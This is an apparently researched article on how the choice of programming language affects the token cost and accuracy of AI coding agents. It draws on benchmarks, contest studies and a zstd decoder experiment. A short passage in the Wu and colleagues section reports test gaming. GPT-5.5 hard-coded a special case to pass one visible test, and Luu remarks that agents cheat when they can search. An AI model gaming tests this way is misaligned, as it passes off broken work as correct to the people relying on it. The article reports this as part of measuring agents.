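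Endoh also argued that a twofold difference in time matters, because a programmer who waits 60 seconds instead of 30 after each prompt loses concentration as well as time. He conceded that the difference between 1 second and half a second wouldn't matter. Luu's experience is different because his agents take so long that he does something else while they work.

Endoh published the post on 5 March 2026. Luu was able to find the faults because Endoh's repository, *mame/ai-coding-lang-bench*, contains the scripts, logs and generated programs. As of June, the repository had not changed since the day of publication, so the tests had not been corrected. Endoh does not appear to have answered Luu's audit publicly.

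### Adding a feature to existing packages

In a comment on Endoh's post, Bazyli Brzóska objected that the results were heavily biased towards new projects, and suggested a benchmark in which agents change complex existing ones. Michael Carroll compared languages on existing software. His company, Coolhand Labs, maintains packages in Ruby, Python and TypeScript that do the same job for its customers, and he needed to add the same fairly simple feature to all three. He describes the results in *AI's favorite coding language is also the most expensive* (2026). He had already argued publicly that Ruby suits agents well, and some people had accused him of trying to provoke an argument.

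Carroll used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. In each session the agent planned the change, a second agent reviewed the code, and the first agent kept fixing problems until the project's automatic checks passed. The first round was unfair because only the Python project had an instruction to run all the checks before finishing. When Carroll gave the other two projects the same instruction, the ranking changed. Ruby was generally fastest and used the fewest tokens, TypeScript came close behind, and Python did much worse.

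He first suspected Python's checking tools, since the project used three separate commands to check style, formatting and tests. Replacing two of them with ruff, a faster combined tool, reduced the rounds of checking per session from between three and five to two, but the number of tokens hardly changed. The logs showed that the agent kept failing to find a working copy of Python. A computer often has several versions installed, each with its own set of libraries, and the agent tried one after another, reading configuration files in between. Python sessions averaged about 25 shell commands, compared with 17 for Ruby and 15 for TypeScript, and most of the extra commands came from this search.

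Carroll then fixed the version of Python, recorded the exact libraries and provided one command that ran all the checks. The results were:

| Python setup | Sessions | Time | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes, with ruff | 4 (median) | 14 min 18 s | 4.9 million |
| Standard setup | 1 | 9 min 31 s | 3.78 million |
| Standard setup, other commands forbidden | 1 | 6 min 3 s | 2.76 million |

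The fastest of these beat Ruby's median time. But a repeat with the same instructions used about as many tokens as the session before it, so much of the last improvement may have been luck. Carroll warns that identical runs sometimes differed twofold in time, and the 19 sessions covered three languages and several setups, so there were only a few for each. The three packages are also separate pieces of software, and one may be easier to change than another.

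His logs are more convincing than his ranking. Python was almost level with Ruby in Endoh's benchmark, which used a single-file program with no outside libraries, but did badly in a real package with a messy environment. TypeScript cost 72% more than Ruby in Endoh's runs but was a close second in Carroll's. The effort needed to get the tools working changed between these tests, while the languages' type systems did not, and a project's owner can reduce that effort without switching languages.

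### The choice of web framework

Web applications are usually built on a framework, which is ready-made code for tasks such as handling requests and building pages. A couple of months after his count of Rosetta Code programs, Alderson ran a test with agents. For *Which web frameworks are most token efficient for AI agents* (2026), he asked Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to build the same simple blog in 19 frameworks. The blog had to list posts, display them, accept new ones through a form and store them in a database. He installed the main packages beforehand and named the libraries to use, so that the agents would spend their tokens on writing code.

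All 19 blogs worked. The agent used the fewest tokens, 26,000, with ASP.NET Minimal API, a small framework for the static language C#. It used the most, 74,000, with Phoenix, a large framework for the dynamic language Elixir. Phoenix generates many files when a project begins, and the agent used many of those tokens to read them. Alderson suspects that the model's training data contained little Phoenix code.

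Small frameworks, including Express for JavaScript, Flask for Python and the C# framework, all fell between 26,000 and 29,000 tokens, so the language made little difference once the framework was small and the tools were in place. Large frameworks ranged from 28,000 tokens for SvelteKit to 74,000 for Phoenix. Alderson concluded that frameworks matter more than languages. The narrow range among small frameworks is better evidence for this than the fact that his gap of 2.9 times between frameworks is wider than the 2.6 he had found between Clojure and C. Those two figures don't show which choice matters more, because the 2.9 compares whole sessions and the 2.6 compares the lengths of finished programs.

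He ran each framework once and says he would ideally repeat every run many times and try a much more complex project. He also had to restart the agents using Rails and Laravel, popular frameworks for Ruby and PHP, because missing system packages had left them stuck. He thought this was fair, since a working developer would have those packages installed, but his figures therefore leave out most of the trouble with tools that made Carroll's Python sessions so expensive.

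Alderson then asked each agent to add categories to its blog. Eighteen succeeded, but the agent using the Java framework Spring Boot broke its application by not updating the database correctly. Most of the additions used between 15,000 and 30,000 tokens, however many the original blog had used. Alderson had expected the large frameworks to make up for their initial token use at this stage, but they didn't. The agent using Go's standard library made a great many tool calls because it had trouble reading dates while upgrading the database, a problem that had little to do with frameworks or types.

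Alderson says that a gap of 2.9 times matters a lot when agents build and modify code hundreds of times a day. His second task suggests that it matters less for modifications. If each new feature takes 20,000 tokens in any framework, then after ten features the blog with the lowest total has used 226,000 tokens and the one with the highest has used 274,000, so the gap has fallen from 2.9 times to 1.2. This estimate may understate the tokens that large frameworks need, because Alderson's agents still had the original session in their context when they added the categories. An agent that came to the Phoenix blog a week later would have to read some of the generated files again.

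## Agents and models on programming-contest problems

Endoh's small version of Git and Alderson's blog were single tasks, so one awkward detail, such as a custom hash, could determine a language's result. Programming contests offer hundreds of tasks. Each requires a short program that reads input and prints an answer, and comes with tests. Contestants can use almost any language. Wu and colleagues based their July 2026 study on such problems. Its title includes the word "tokenmaxxing", which means giving agents work just to run up token use, as some programmers do to meet company targets. The three researchers consider this pointless and possibly unethical, but their measurements show which languages use the most tokens.

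The problems came from LiveCodeBench, which collects them from contest websites. Of its 880 problems, 499 do not depend on Python starter code, and the researchers randomly picked 100 of those. Five models attempted each problem in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 sessions. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three open-weight models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2). Agents had 40 turns and ten minutes per problem. They worked in a simple harness, mini-swe-agent, with the compilers and project files already in place, so the setup work that may have held back static languages in Endoh's benchmark should have mattered less.

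The researchers counted output tokens, meaning everything the model writes, including reasoning that the provider hides from the user. They left out the tokens it reads, because providers process repeated text cheaply. Python is the only dynamic language of the four, so the results can't support conclusions about dynamic languages as a class.

### Measuring languages on the same problem

Contest problems range from trivial to very hard. Suppose an agent uses 600 tokens in Python and 780 in OCaml on an easy problem, then 20,000 and 26,000 on a hard one. OCaml uses 1.3 times as many tokens on both problems, but the difference in tokens is 33 times as large on the hard one, so a simple average would mostly reflect that problem.

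Wu and colleagues estimated this kind of ratio with a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that suits data in which the same items (here, problems) appear under several conditions (here, languages). For each of the five language models, they fitted the equation

log(tokens) = baseline of the problem + effect of the language + random variation

Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences, so a given ratio counts the same on easy and hard problems. Each problem gets its own baseline, which accounts for its difficulty. Python's effect is zero by definition, and an effect of 0.26 for OCaml would mean it used e^0.26, or about 1.3, times as many tokens as Python. The model is "mixed" because the researchers estimated a separate effect for each language but treated the 100 problems as a random sample from a larger pool. Since agents attempted every problem in every language,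 each language's result is close to a geometric average of 100 ratios, one per problem.

These are the output tokens relative to Python:

| Model | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 |

All the differences from Python are statistically significant except Gemma's in Java and Rust. Every model used more tokens in OCaml than in Python, though GLM and GPT-5.5 used slightly more in Rust than in OCaml. Even the largest of these ratios is small compared with the differences between problems, which accounted for 73% to 97% of the variation in token use.

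A lack of training data could explain OCaml's result. The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, holds about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java after duplicates are removed, but only 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. A lack of data explains Java's result less well, because four of the five models used 18% to 34% more tokens in Java than in Python, even though Java has about as much public code.

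The ratios describe a typical problem, whereas a user pays for all of them, including the failures. An appendix gives the total output tokens in each language divided by the number of problems the agent solved at some point:

| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 31,768 | 23,928 | 29,190 | 45,390 |
| Qwen3.6 | 22,451 | 26,832 | 22,065 | 27,331 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,979 | 2,511 | 3,217 | 3,251 |
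| GPT-5.5 | 1,998 | 2,150 | 2,630 | 2,181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6,099 | 4,795 | 4,534 | 5,648 |

By this measure Python is the cheapest language for only two models, and for Sonnet it is the most expensive. A few very long sessions cause the reversal. Sonnet's median Python session took 1,348 tokens, but its average was 5,630. These totals depend so heavily on a few hard problems that a second run might well rank the languages differently. Still, a programmer can't assume that the ratios in the first table would translate into equal savings on a bill.

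### Where the extra tokens go

Longer programs explain little of the difference in session length for the three open-weight models. Their median final program was 82 tokens longer in OCaml than in Python (272 versus 190), while their median session was about 4,200 tokens longer (6,706 versus 2,548). The final program made up between 4.5% and 8.4% of a typical session's output, depending on the language.

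Program length may matter more for GPT-5.5. Its median session used 643 tokens in Python and 890 in Java. It used slightly fewer reasoning tokens in Java (198, compared with 244 in Python), so the increase was in the code and commands it wrote. The appendix on program length leaves out GPT-5.5, but the open-weight models' Java programs were 86 tokens longer than their Python ones. If GPT-5.5's programs differed by the same amount, longer programs would account for about a third of the increase. A model that wastes few tokens on mistakes uses a larger share of its tokens on the program itself, which somewhat supports Alderson's reasoning, at least on short tasks.

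To see what the agents did with the rest, Wu and colleagues recovered every version of every solution and ran the tests on it, whether or not the agent had. They then had GPT-5 mini label the work between one version and the next, for example as fixing a bug or tidying the code, and reviewed all the labels by hand.

In OCaml, the weaker models often could not get their programs to compile. On a problem called abc311_d, for example, Gemma chose an algorithm and implemented it, but the compiler reported type errors. Gemma edited the program and the compiler rejected it again, 14 times in a row. From turn 8 to turn 14, Gemma alternated between exact copies of two earlier attempts. While reasoning, it finally identified the specific error and fixed it, and its original algorithm passed every test.

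Much the same happened on other problems. Of Gemma's failed OCaml versions, 92% did not compile and 8% compiled but gave wrong answers. Gemma had at least one such run of unproductive changes on 71% of the problems in OCaml, compared with 15% in Python, 19% in Java and 15% in Rust. Java and Rust also have compilers that reject type errors, and Rust's is famously strict, so static checking alone can't explain why Gemma got stuck in OCaml. Its training data probably included too little OCaml for it to interpret the error messages.

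Output tokens alone don't capture all of the extra token use, because additional turns also add input tokens. Gemma's median OCaml session used about twice as many output tokens as its median Python session, but nearly nine times as many input tokens (84,781 against 9,558). GPT-5.5's input was only 18% higher for OCaml than for Python.

The second source of waste was work on solutions that were already correct. Gemma produced a median of 1,820 tokens before its first correct Python solution and 3,628 afterwards. In Rust, the medians were 2,026 and 7,312. On problem arc194_e, it had a correct Python program by turn 2, but restarted after describing the logic as "not quite right". It added only comments on turn 9 and raised the recursion limit on turn 12, although the program used no recursion. The session ran out of time before Gemma submitted anything. GPT-5.5 typically wrote about 43 tokens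 after its first correct solution, little more than the message that ends the session.

Gemma could have stopped sooner by running the tests. The prompt included instructions for running them and specified that no other tests mattered, but Gemma and Qwen often checked their work against inputs they had made up, or rewrote it without running anything. In 44 sessions, Gemma solved the problem without a test run in which all the tests passed, and in 43 of those it never ran the test script. Sixteen of the 44 sessions were in Python and only three were in Java. The Python sessions continued for a median of about 45,500 tokens after the correct solution, which may partly explain why Gemma appears to use relatively few tokens in Java.

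Agents also used code to work through problems. Qwen wrote one Java solution with 35 lines of code and 3,439 lines of comments. Sonnet worked through a problem in a 700-line Python file before writing its answer in Rust. GPT-5.5 often tried out its ideas in Python before writing in another language, doing so on 27% of the OCaml problems, 19% of the Rust ones and 18% of the Java ones. On arc194_e, the problem Gemma failed to solve, Sonnet spent 23 turns writing Python experiments to find the mathematical rule behind the answer, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt. Such experiments use extra tokens, but here the tokens went into solving the problem, and the unfamiliar language caused no trouble.

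### Luu's objections

Luu found the study when he asked ChatGPT for discussions of how languages affect agents. He objects that it covers only four languages, uses worse models than his own experiments and sets toy problems. The problems are indeed small, as GPT-5.5's median output was below 1,000 tokens in every language and the cost of its 400 sessions averaged about 25 cents. Wu and colleagues accept that their findings may not carry over to work on large repositories. They expect the waste to be worse there, because their agents did unnecessary work even with every test available and a script to run them.

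The objection about models applies mainly to Gemma and Qwen, which produced most of the endless loops and needless polishing. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 rarely behaved this way, yet still used 16% to 36% more tokens on the same problem in the three static languages. A newer model might narrow that gap, but the weak models' failures did not cause it.

Luu's other complaint is that the agents could see the tests. In his own work on a larger program, agents with visible tests wrote brittle code that failed on new inputs. Wu and colleagues chose visible tests because programmers in everyday work "don't hide their tests from agents" and tell the agents to continue until everything passes. To check for cheating, they had a language model flag suspicious programs and then inspected each one themselves. They found two cases in 2,000 sessions, both from GPT-5.5 on the same problem. It had worked out a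 nearly correct rule and added a special case for the one test that the rule failed.

That count covers only what the model flagged, and without holdout tests the researchers couldn't check whether other programs were brittle in less obvious ways. But agents have less reason to game the tests on a contest problem than on a large program. The correct solution is short and the median problem has 22 tests, so writing the real algorithm is often easier than writing code that only passes the tests. And brittle solutions would distort the comparison only if agents wrote more of them in one language than in another.

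### Writing a program that writes the program

Agents that prototype in Python still have to write the final program in the required language. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) describes agents that avoided this step. The researchers tested six agents on four esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck programs use only eight symbols, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Befunge-98 code runs in several directions across a grid, Whitespace uses only blank characters, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play.

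The 80 problems in each language were short exercises, such as sorting numbers, that models solve almost perfectly in Python. An agent could run its code locally any number of times and had three chances to pass six hidden tests. On average over the four languages, GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" effort level solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects, the best and worst scores among the same six agents are less than seven points apart.

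For Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents usually wrote a Python program that generated the code, though nothing in the prompt suggested this. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator that printed 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed all six. The generator let Opus name memory cells and reuse tested code. When writing Brainfuck by hand, Opus had to remember what every cell held, and a small edit could break the rest of the program.

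To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues forbade them, and in other runs had the two best agents write the generators in a different language. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved:

| How the agent wrote Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| With a Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| With a JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
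| With a Rust generator | 55 | 79 |
| Directly | 27 | 29 |

GPT-5.4 did as well with Rust as with Python, so the generator could be written in any language the agent knew well. Both agents did much worse when they had to write Befunge-98 directly.

Weaker agents could not build the tools for the method, but some could use it once they were given the tools. Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems after written advice to use a generator. It solved 64 when the researchers gave it a small library of helper code with no solutions in it. With the library, GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, while Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7.

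Using a Python program to generate Brainfuck is a sensible way to pass a test, but few projects would want to work this way. People would have to read and maintain the Python program, so the nominal choice of language would hardly matter. The results also provide little evidence about languages such as OCaml or J, which are unfamiliar to models but far easier to write by hand. Even among the four esoteric languages, writing the code directly was often good enough in Whitespace and Shakespeare.

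### The case for Elixir

Some programmers believe Elixir suits models better than any other language. If familiarity matters this much, Elixir should instead be at a disadvantage, because it is a functional language from the early 2010s with a small share of the world's code. When a reader asked Endoh why he had left it out, another reader replied that it should be the best according to AutoCodeBench.

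*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on 3,920 problems in 20 languages. For 97.5% of the Elixir problems, at least one model found a solution, the highest share for any language. Claude Opus 4 solved 80.3% of the Elixir problems, compared with 74.9% of the C# problems and 72.5% of the Kotlin problems.

José Valim, who created Elixir, based his case on these numbers in Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI*, published in February 2026. He gives several reasons for the result. Because Elixir data is immutable, a function can't alter a value that other code is using, so a model can understand a few lines without reading the whole program. The documentation often contains examples that the test suite runs, so models learn from examples that work. Elixir has also stayed on version 1 since 2014, so old code in the training data is still correct.

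In the same table, Opus 4 solves only 40.3% of the Python problems and 28.1% of the PHP ones. The model is unlikely to be twice as good at Elixir as at Python, the language developers use most to test and train it. Each language had its own set of problems, and the Elixir ones were probably easier.

For Python, Java and four other languages, Chou and colleagues had a DeepSeek model turn real code into solutions, tests and problem statements. They had too little code for the other 14 languages, so they translated leftover problems, using Python ones for Elixir. To remove easy problems, they gave each one ten times to a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and discarded those it solved every time. This removed about a quarter of the Python problems. But a weak model that is poor at Elixir will sometimes fail even an easy Elixir problem, and a single failure kept a problem in the benchmark.

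In an invented example of this effect, a strong model faces 100 candidate problems in each of two languages, one popular and one obscure, and is equally good at both. It solves all 25 easy problems and 30 of the 75 harder ones in each language. The filter removes the easy problems in the popular language, so the model scores 30 out of 75, or 40%. It removes nothing in the obscure language, where the model scores 55 out of 100, or 55%.

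Chou and colleagues themselves write that the strong models probably scored better in less common languages because the weak model "struggles to filter out simple problems" there. They also report that in the six languages with original problems, the filter lowered the scores of four strong models by 18 to 21 percentage points. If the filter removed almost no problems in Elixir, that would account for roughly half of the 40-point gap between Elixir and Python for Opus 4.

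Faulty problems may account for some of the rest. Human annotators checked a sample of problems in the six main languages and judged 83.5% of the Python ones valid, the lowest share of the six. Nobody checked the Elixir problems. The 97.5% ceiling may therefore be high partly because few of the Elixir problems were impossible to solve.

A smaller version of the benchmark leaves out problems that almost no model solved and problems that most models solved. On this version Opus 4 scored 65.6% in Elixir, close to its average of 64.5% across all 20 languages, and Elixir ranked ninth. So Elixir's lead came from problems that most models solved. This doesn't prove that Elixir is average, though, because choosing problems by how many models solved them would also shrink a real advantage.

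### The same problems in every language

A fairer test gives models identical problems. Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, did this with the LiveCodeBench problems, 12 languages and 24 publicly available models. Elixir was not one of the 12, but DeepSeek-R1-0528 took part in both benchmarks, and its scores in some of the languages they share show how far the choice of problems can move a ranking:

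| Language | AutoCodeBench (different problems) | Multi-LCB (same problems) |
|---|---|---|
| C# | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| Kotlin | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Java | 52.7% | 67.8% |
| Python | 38.8% | 66.3% |
| Rust | 37.2% | 63.1% |
| PHP | 28.6% | 61.6% |

Across the 12 languages in both benchmarks, the model's best and worst scores were 47 points apart on AutoCodeBench and 13 points apart on Multi-LCB. AutoCodeBench scores can be used to rank models within one language, but not to rank the languages.

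Python had the highest average score across the 24 models in Multi-LCB, at 48%, followed by Java and C++ at about 44%. Most of the others, including JavaScript, Ruby, Go and Rust, averaged between 33% and 39%, and Scala was last with less than 29%. Neither static nor dynamic languages ranked consistently higher. Ivanova and colleagues attribute Python's lead to training, especially the training that teaches models to reason. The most uneven model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, solved 64.4% of the problems in Python and 2.8% in Rust, while GPT-OSS-120B solved 71.1% in Python and 70.5% in Rust.

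For Elixir itself, there is a comparison on HackerNoon that used 100 problems from the contest site LeetCode. All of them appeared between October 2025 and February 2026, so four of the five models could not have seen them in training. Each model gave one answer per problem, and LeetCode's own system judged it:

| Model | Python | Java | Rust | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 52% | 51% | 35% |
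| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 82% | 77% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 93% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 93% | 94% | 80% | 63% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 73% | 65% | 65% | 30% |

Elixir was 15 to 43 points behind Python for four of the models, too much to attribute to chance. The article treats none of the differences between Python and Rust as significant, but GPT-5 mini's 13-point difference exceeds the article's threshold of 12.3.

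The author attributes Elixir's weaker results to a lack of training data, since GitHub has about 26.5 million public Python repositories and 120,000 Elixir ones. Elixir may also be poorly suited to contest problems. Many standard algorithms change an array in place, which is awkward or slow with immutable data, and the comparison counted correct programs that ran too slowly as failures. Web applications would rarely have this problem. But Gemini 3 Flash did almost as well in Elixir as in Python, so the handicap is not inherent to the language. It was the newest of the five models, which is a reason to expect the gap to shrink.

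### From single answers to agents

AutoCodeBench's main scores, Multi-LCB and the LeetCode comparison measure single answers. The model writes a program without running it, and one missing bracket makes it fail. An agent would see the error message and add the bracket. When Chou and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V3 its error messages and let it try again up to three times, its score across all languages rose from 48.1% to 59.7%, with most of the gain coming from the first retry.

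An agent can therefore make up for less accurate first attempts by using more tokens. In the sessions that Wu and colleagues ran, GPT-5.5's first version was correct on 90 of the 100 Python problems, while in OCaml at least 27 first versions failed. If those had been its only attempts, Python would have had a clear lead. By the end, GPT-5.5 had solved all 100 problems in Python and 97 in OCaml, and the main difference was that OCaml took 30% more tokens.

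Single-answer scores are a poor guide to the amount of extra work. If every attempt were independent and took the same amount of work, GPT-5 mini's scores of 93% in Python and 63% in Elixir would mean averages of 1.08 and 1.59 attempts, or 48% more work in Elixir. But an agent doesn't start afresh each time. It may repair a syntax error in a few tokens, or keep trying without making progress, as Gemma did in OCaml. How easily it recovers depends on the error messages and how well the model understands them, which single-answer scores don't measure.

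Valim argues that Elixir should also do well with agents, because its compiler gives clear warnings without stopping the work and an agent can inspect a running program. He acknowledges that the Tencent researchers tested only single answers and that, for agents, "we don't have the receipts". The little evidence that exists is unfavorable. At readers' request, Endoh ran his Git task in Elixir twice. The runs took 167 and 392 seconds and cost $0.71 and $1.20, while two Ruby runs took about 80 seconds and cost $0.38 each. Kotlin, another of AutoCodeBench's leaders, cost $0.89 and $0.71. Two runs are too few for a reliable average, and the custom hash may have been unusually hard to write in Elixir.

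## Dan Luu's first experiment, a zstd decoder

Luu wanted to test the popular claim on a job too large for an agent to finish in a minute or two. He chose a decoder for Zstandard, or zstd, a method of compressing data without losing any of it. Yann Collet developed zstd at Facebook, which released it as open-source software in 2016, and Linux, Windows, Chrome and Firefox now support it. A decoder restores the original file from the compressed one. Luu says having an agent write one costs about $20, whereas Endoh's small Git programs averaged less than a dollar each.

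### What a decoder has to do

Collet and Kucherawy (2021) specify the format in *Zstandard Compression and the 'application/zstd' Media Type*, an RFC, which is one of the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish technical specifications. A compressed file contains one or more frames, and each frame contains blocks that each expand to at most 128 KB. Some blocks hold uncompressed data, or a single byte and the number of times to repeat it. Compressed blocks are harder to decode. They start with literals, which are bytes the decoder copies to the output unchanged. The sequences follow. Each sequence consists of three numbers: how many literals to copy, how far back to go in the output, and how many bytes to copy from there.

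In an invented example, a block for the text "banana band" contains the literals "ban d" and two sequences. The decoder rebuilds the text like this:

| Step | Action | Output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1, literals | Copy 3 literals | "ban" |
| Sequence 1, match | Go back 2 bytes, copy 3 | "banana" |
| Sequence 2, literals | Copy 1 literal (the space) | "banana " |
| Sequence 2, match | Go back 7 bytes, copy 3 | "banana ban" |
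| End of block | Copy the remaining literal | "banana band" |

The first match copies three bytes starting two bytes back, so the third byte it copies is one it has just written. A program that read all three bytes before writing any would get the third byte wrong.

Compressed blocks usually pack this information into as few bits as possible. For literals, zstd can use Huffman coding, which gives common bytes short codes and rare bytes long ones. For the numbers in the sequences, it uses Finite State Entropy. The decoder keeps a number, called the state, and looks it up in a table. The table entry contains a symbol, a baseline and the number of bits to read next. The decoder adds the value of those bits to the baseline to get the next state. In an example from Collet and Kucherawy, the table has 128 states, and one symbol is assigned to five of them. For three of the five, the decoder reads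 5 bits, so each can lead to 32 different states. For the other two, it reads 4 bits, so each can lead to 16. Together, the five can lead to every state in the table exactly once (3 × 32 + 2 × 16 = 128).

The decoder has to read these bits backwards, starting from the end of the data. It also has to handle exceptions that are easy to miss. For example, a sequence can use the codes 1, 2 and 3 for the three most recently used distances instead of spelling them out. But if the sequence copies no literals, the codes shift by one place, and code 3 means the most recent distance minus one byte. A decoder without this exception would still decode many files correctly but garble others.

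A specification this exact allows a fair comparison of languages. It determines the correct output for nearly every input, down to the byte, so scoring needs no judgement about quality. It doesn't assume any particular programming language, and a decoder needs little more than arrays and arithmetic, so the quality of a language's outside libraries matters less than it would for a web application. The task is unusual, however. Luu concedes that few programmers ever receive a specification this thorough, and most rarely handle individual bits.

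### How Luu ran the test

Luu gave the agents the zstd RFC and the published list of its errors, and told them to write a complete decoder without worrying about speed. The agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, inside a container with no internet access, and never saw the tests. Luu collected 40 programs per language at each effort level and ran 34 tests on each program, for a total of 1,360 test results per language at each level. He recorded the cost and duration of the runs as well as the scores.

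The tests covered cases that a careful reader could work out from the RFC. Luu did not try to catch very rare errors, and he once found a data corruption bug in zstd itself, which is fairly well tested. The largest test used 4 GiB of data and the time limit was two and a half hours, so a decoder could pass at less than half a megabyte per second. Running slowly therefore had almost no effect on a language's results. At medium effort, only eight test runs exceeded the limit, not counting infinite loops: two each in Clojure, J and Tcl, and one each in Factor and PHP.

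Endoh's agents, and those of Wu and colleagues, could run the tests and stop when everything passed. Luu's agents couldn't see the tests, so they had to decide for themselves when a decoder was finished, and the cost of a run depended partly on how much checking they chose to do. A low cost might mean that the language was easy to write or that the agent stopped too early, so Luu plotted cost and correctness together.

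Luu compared two effort levels, medium and ultra. Medium is the default when developers use the model directly, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. Ultra is a feature of the software around the model. By default, it coordinates four agents in parallel, which uses more tokens but gives stronger results sooner, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Some people had told Luu to leave ultra out of a test of models because it isn't part of the model itself. He kept it because many programmers use Codex or Claude Code with the options provided and don't care which part of the product does the work. But any difference between his medium and ultra results could come from having several agents as well as from harder thinking.

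Dollar costs also depend on OpenAI's prices. At launch in July, a million input tokens cost $5 and a million output tokens cost $30. OpenAI later listed them at $4 and $20. Since the price of output fell by a third and that of input by only a fifth, the new prices would make the same sessions look relatively cheaper in languages where agents write a lot and read little.

When Luu ran the test, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best GPT model available to the public. Its first successor, GPT-6 Astra, came out on 3 September, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The gain in coding may be modest. Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering tasks in real projects, according to InfoQ (2026), while OpenAI had reported 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's release alone is unlikely to have made Luu's results out of date, though a newer model could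 easily lack a particular bad habit of Sol's.

One reader of the essay thought the ban on internet access was unrealistic. This reader's own agent often downloads a library's source code to see how it works, and had already found that Microsoft's .NET 11 will include zstd, which reduces the job to about one line. Python has included zstd since October 2025. Luu banned internet access because models often cheat when they can search, and because plenty of real problems have no finished solution online. He was right to do so for comparing languages, since agents that could download a decoder would have differed mainly in how quickly they found one. But the ban also cut agents off from online documentation, which an agent writing J probably needs more than one writing Python, so the test may exaggerate how badly agents do in obscure languages.

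### Results at medium and ultra effort

At medium effort, the results largely agreed with the popular claim. Apart from the more obscure languages, the dynamic languages as a group were cheaper and produced more correct code than the static ones. The best dynamic languages also took slightly less time. Luu says someone who looked only at these results might reach the same conclusion as Alderson.

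At ultra effort, the results were mixed. A couple of static languages did best, and more static than dynamic languages were among the better performers. Neither group consistently took less time.

The ultra results don't establish that static languages are better. The number of static languages among the leaders depends partly on how many Luu tested. The ultra scores were also bunched near the maximum, which Luu regrets. Each of the 34 tests is worth about 3 percentage points, so with scores this close, one awkward test can change the order of the leading languages. A harder set of tests might have separated them or shown that they were equal.

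The medium-effort results deserve more weight than Luu gives them. He calls the claim "maybe at best vaguely directionally true", and it did fail at ultra effort. But medium is the model's default, and the mainstream dynamic languages' lead there is in the same direction as Endoh's finding for Ruby, Python and JavaScript, though Luu used a much larger program and hidden tests. The claim would have been reasonable advice for a programmer who wanted a zstd decoder from this model at medium effort. However, Luu found no extreme differences among the mainstream languages at either effort level, so his results don't support the idea that choosing a dynamic language cuts the cost to a half or a third.

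The exceptions were assembly language and the obscure languages. Assembly is a readable form of the processor's instructions, and people also find it slow and hard to write. Obscure languages such as Factor did badly, and so did J, the tersest language in Alderson's count. More popular languages also tended to do somewhat better in this experiment. Luu suspects that AI companies make little effort to train models on obscure languages, for example by generating practice exercises in them. He allows that someone with a very large budget could train a model to write a favorite language well, but he thinks ordinary users should choose a mainstream one.

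### Could the model have remembered a decoder?

Another reader suggested that the mainstream languages may have had such similar results because the model had seen working decoders in its training data and translated one of them into whichever language Luu asked for.

GPT-5.6 had very likely seen zstd decoders in training and could have remembered them. The official zstd code is public, and the project also offers an *Educational Decoder*, a self-contained C version that follows the layout of the specification to help people learn. GPT-5.6's training data included publicly available internet material, according to OpenAI's safety report on the model, and its knowledge extends to February 2026.

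It is harder to say how much this helped. A reader asked Claude whether it could write a decoder in Python from memory, and Claude predicted that its program would have the right structure but fail on a real file. This is weak evidence, because Claude was guessing about its own abilities and was not the model Luu tested. Luu's agents also had the full specification, so they needed to remember less.

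One test that Luu removed gives slight evidence that the agents were reproducing the official zstd code. The test uses an unusual input, and the RFC is ambiguous about whether that input is legal. Only about 10% of agents passed on their first try, and the official zstd program fails too. The shared failure could also arise because the RFC's wording leads most readers to the same interpretation. Agents passed this test more often in some languages than in others, which Luu finds interesting but doesn't explain.

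The model probably had not memorized a finished decoder in every language. In Clojure, most of the medium programs contained an error that anyone would have noticed after decoding a few ordinary files, so they can't have been faithful copies of a working Clojure decoder. The model may still have remembered the overall method from C and made mistakes writing it in Clojure. In that case, the experiment shows how well the model can write a familiar algorithm in different languages, but is weaker evidence about programs nobody has written before. Luu did not formally screen for memorized programs, although the researchers in a larger study of rebuilding software did.

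### The Clojure byte error

Of the 40 Clojure programs written at medium effort, 36 failed tests because they misused one conversion function. At ultra effort, the same error affected 5 of 40.

A byte has eight bits, so it can take 256 values. Python treats them as the numbers 0 to 255. Java, whose platform Clojure normally runs on, treats them as –128 to 127. Bytes above 127 in Python are 256 lower in Java, so the same bits represent 234 in Python and –22 in Java.

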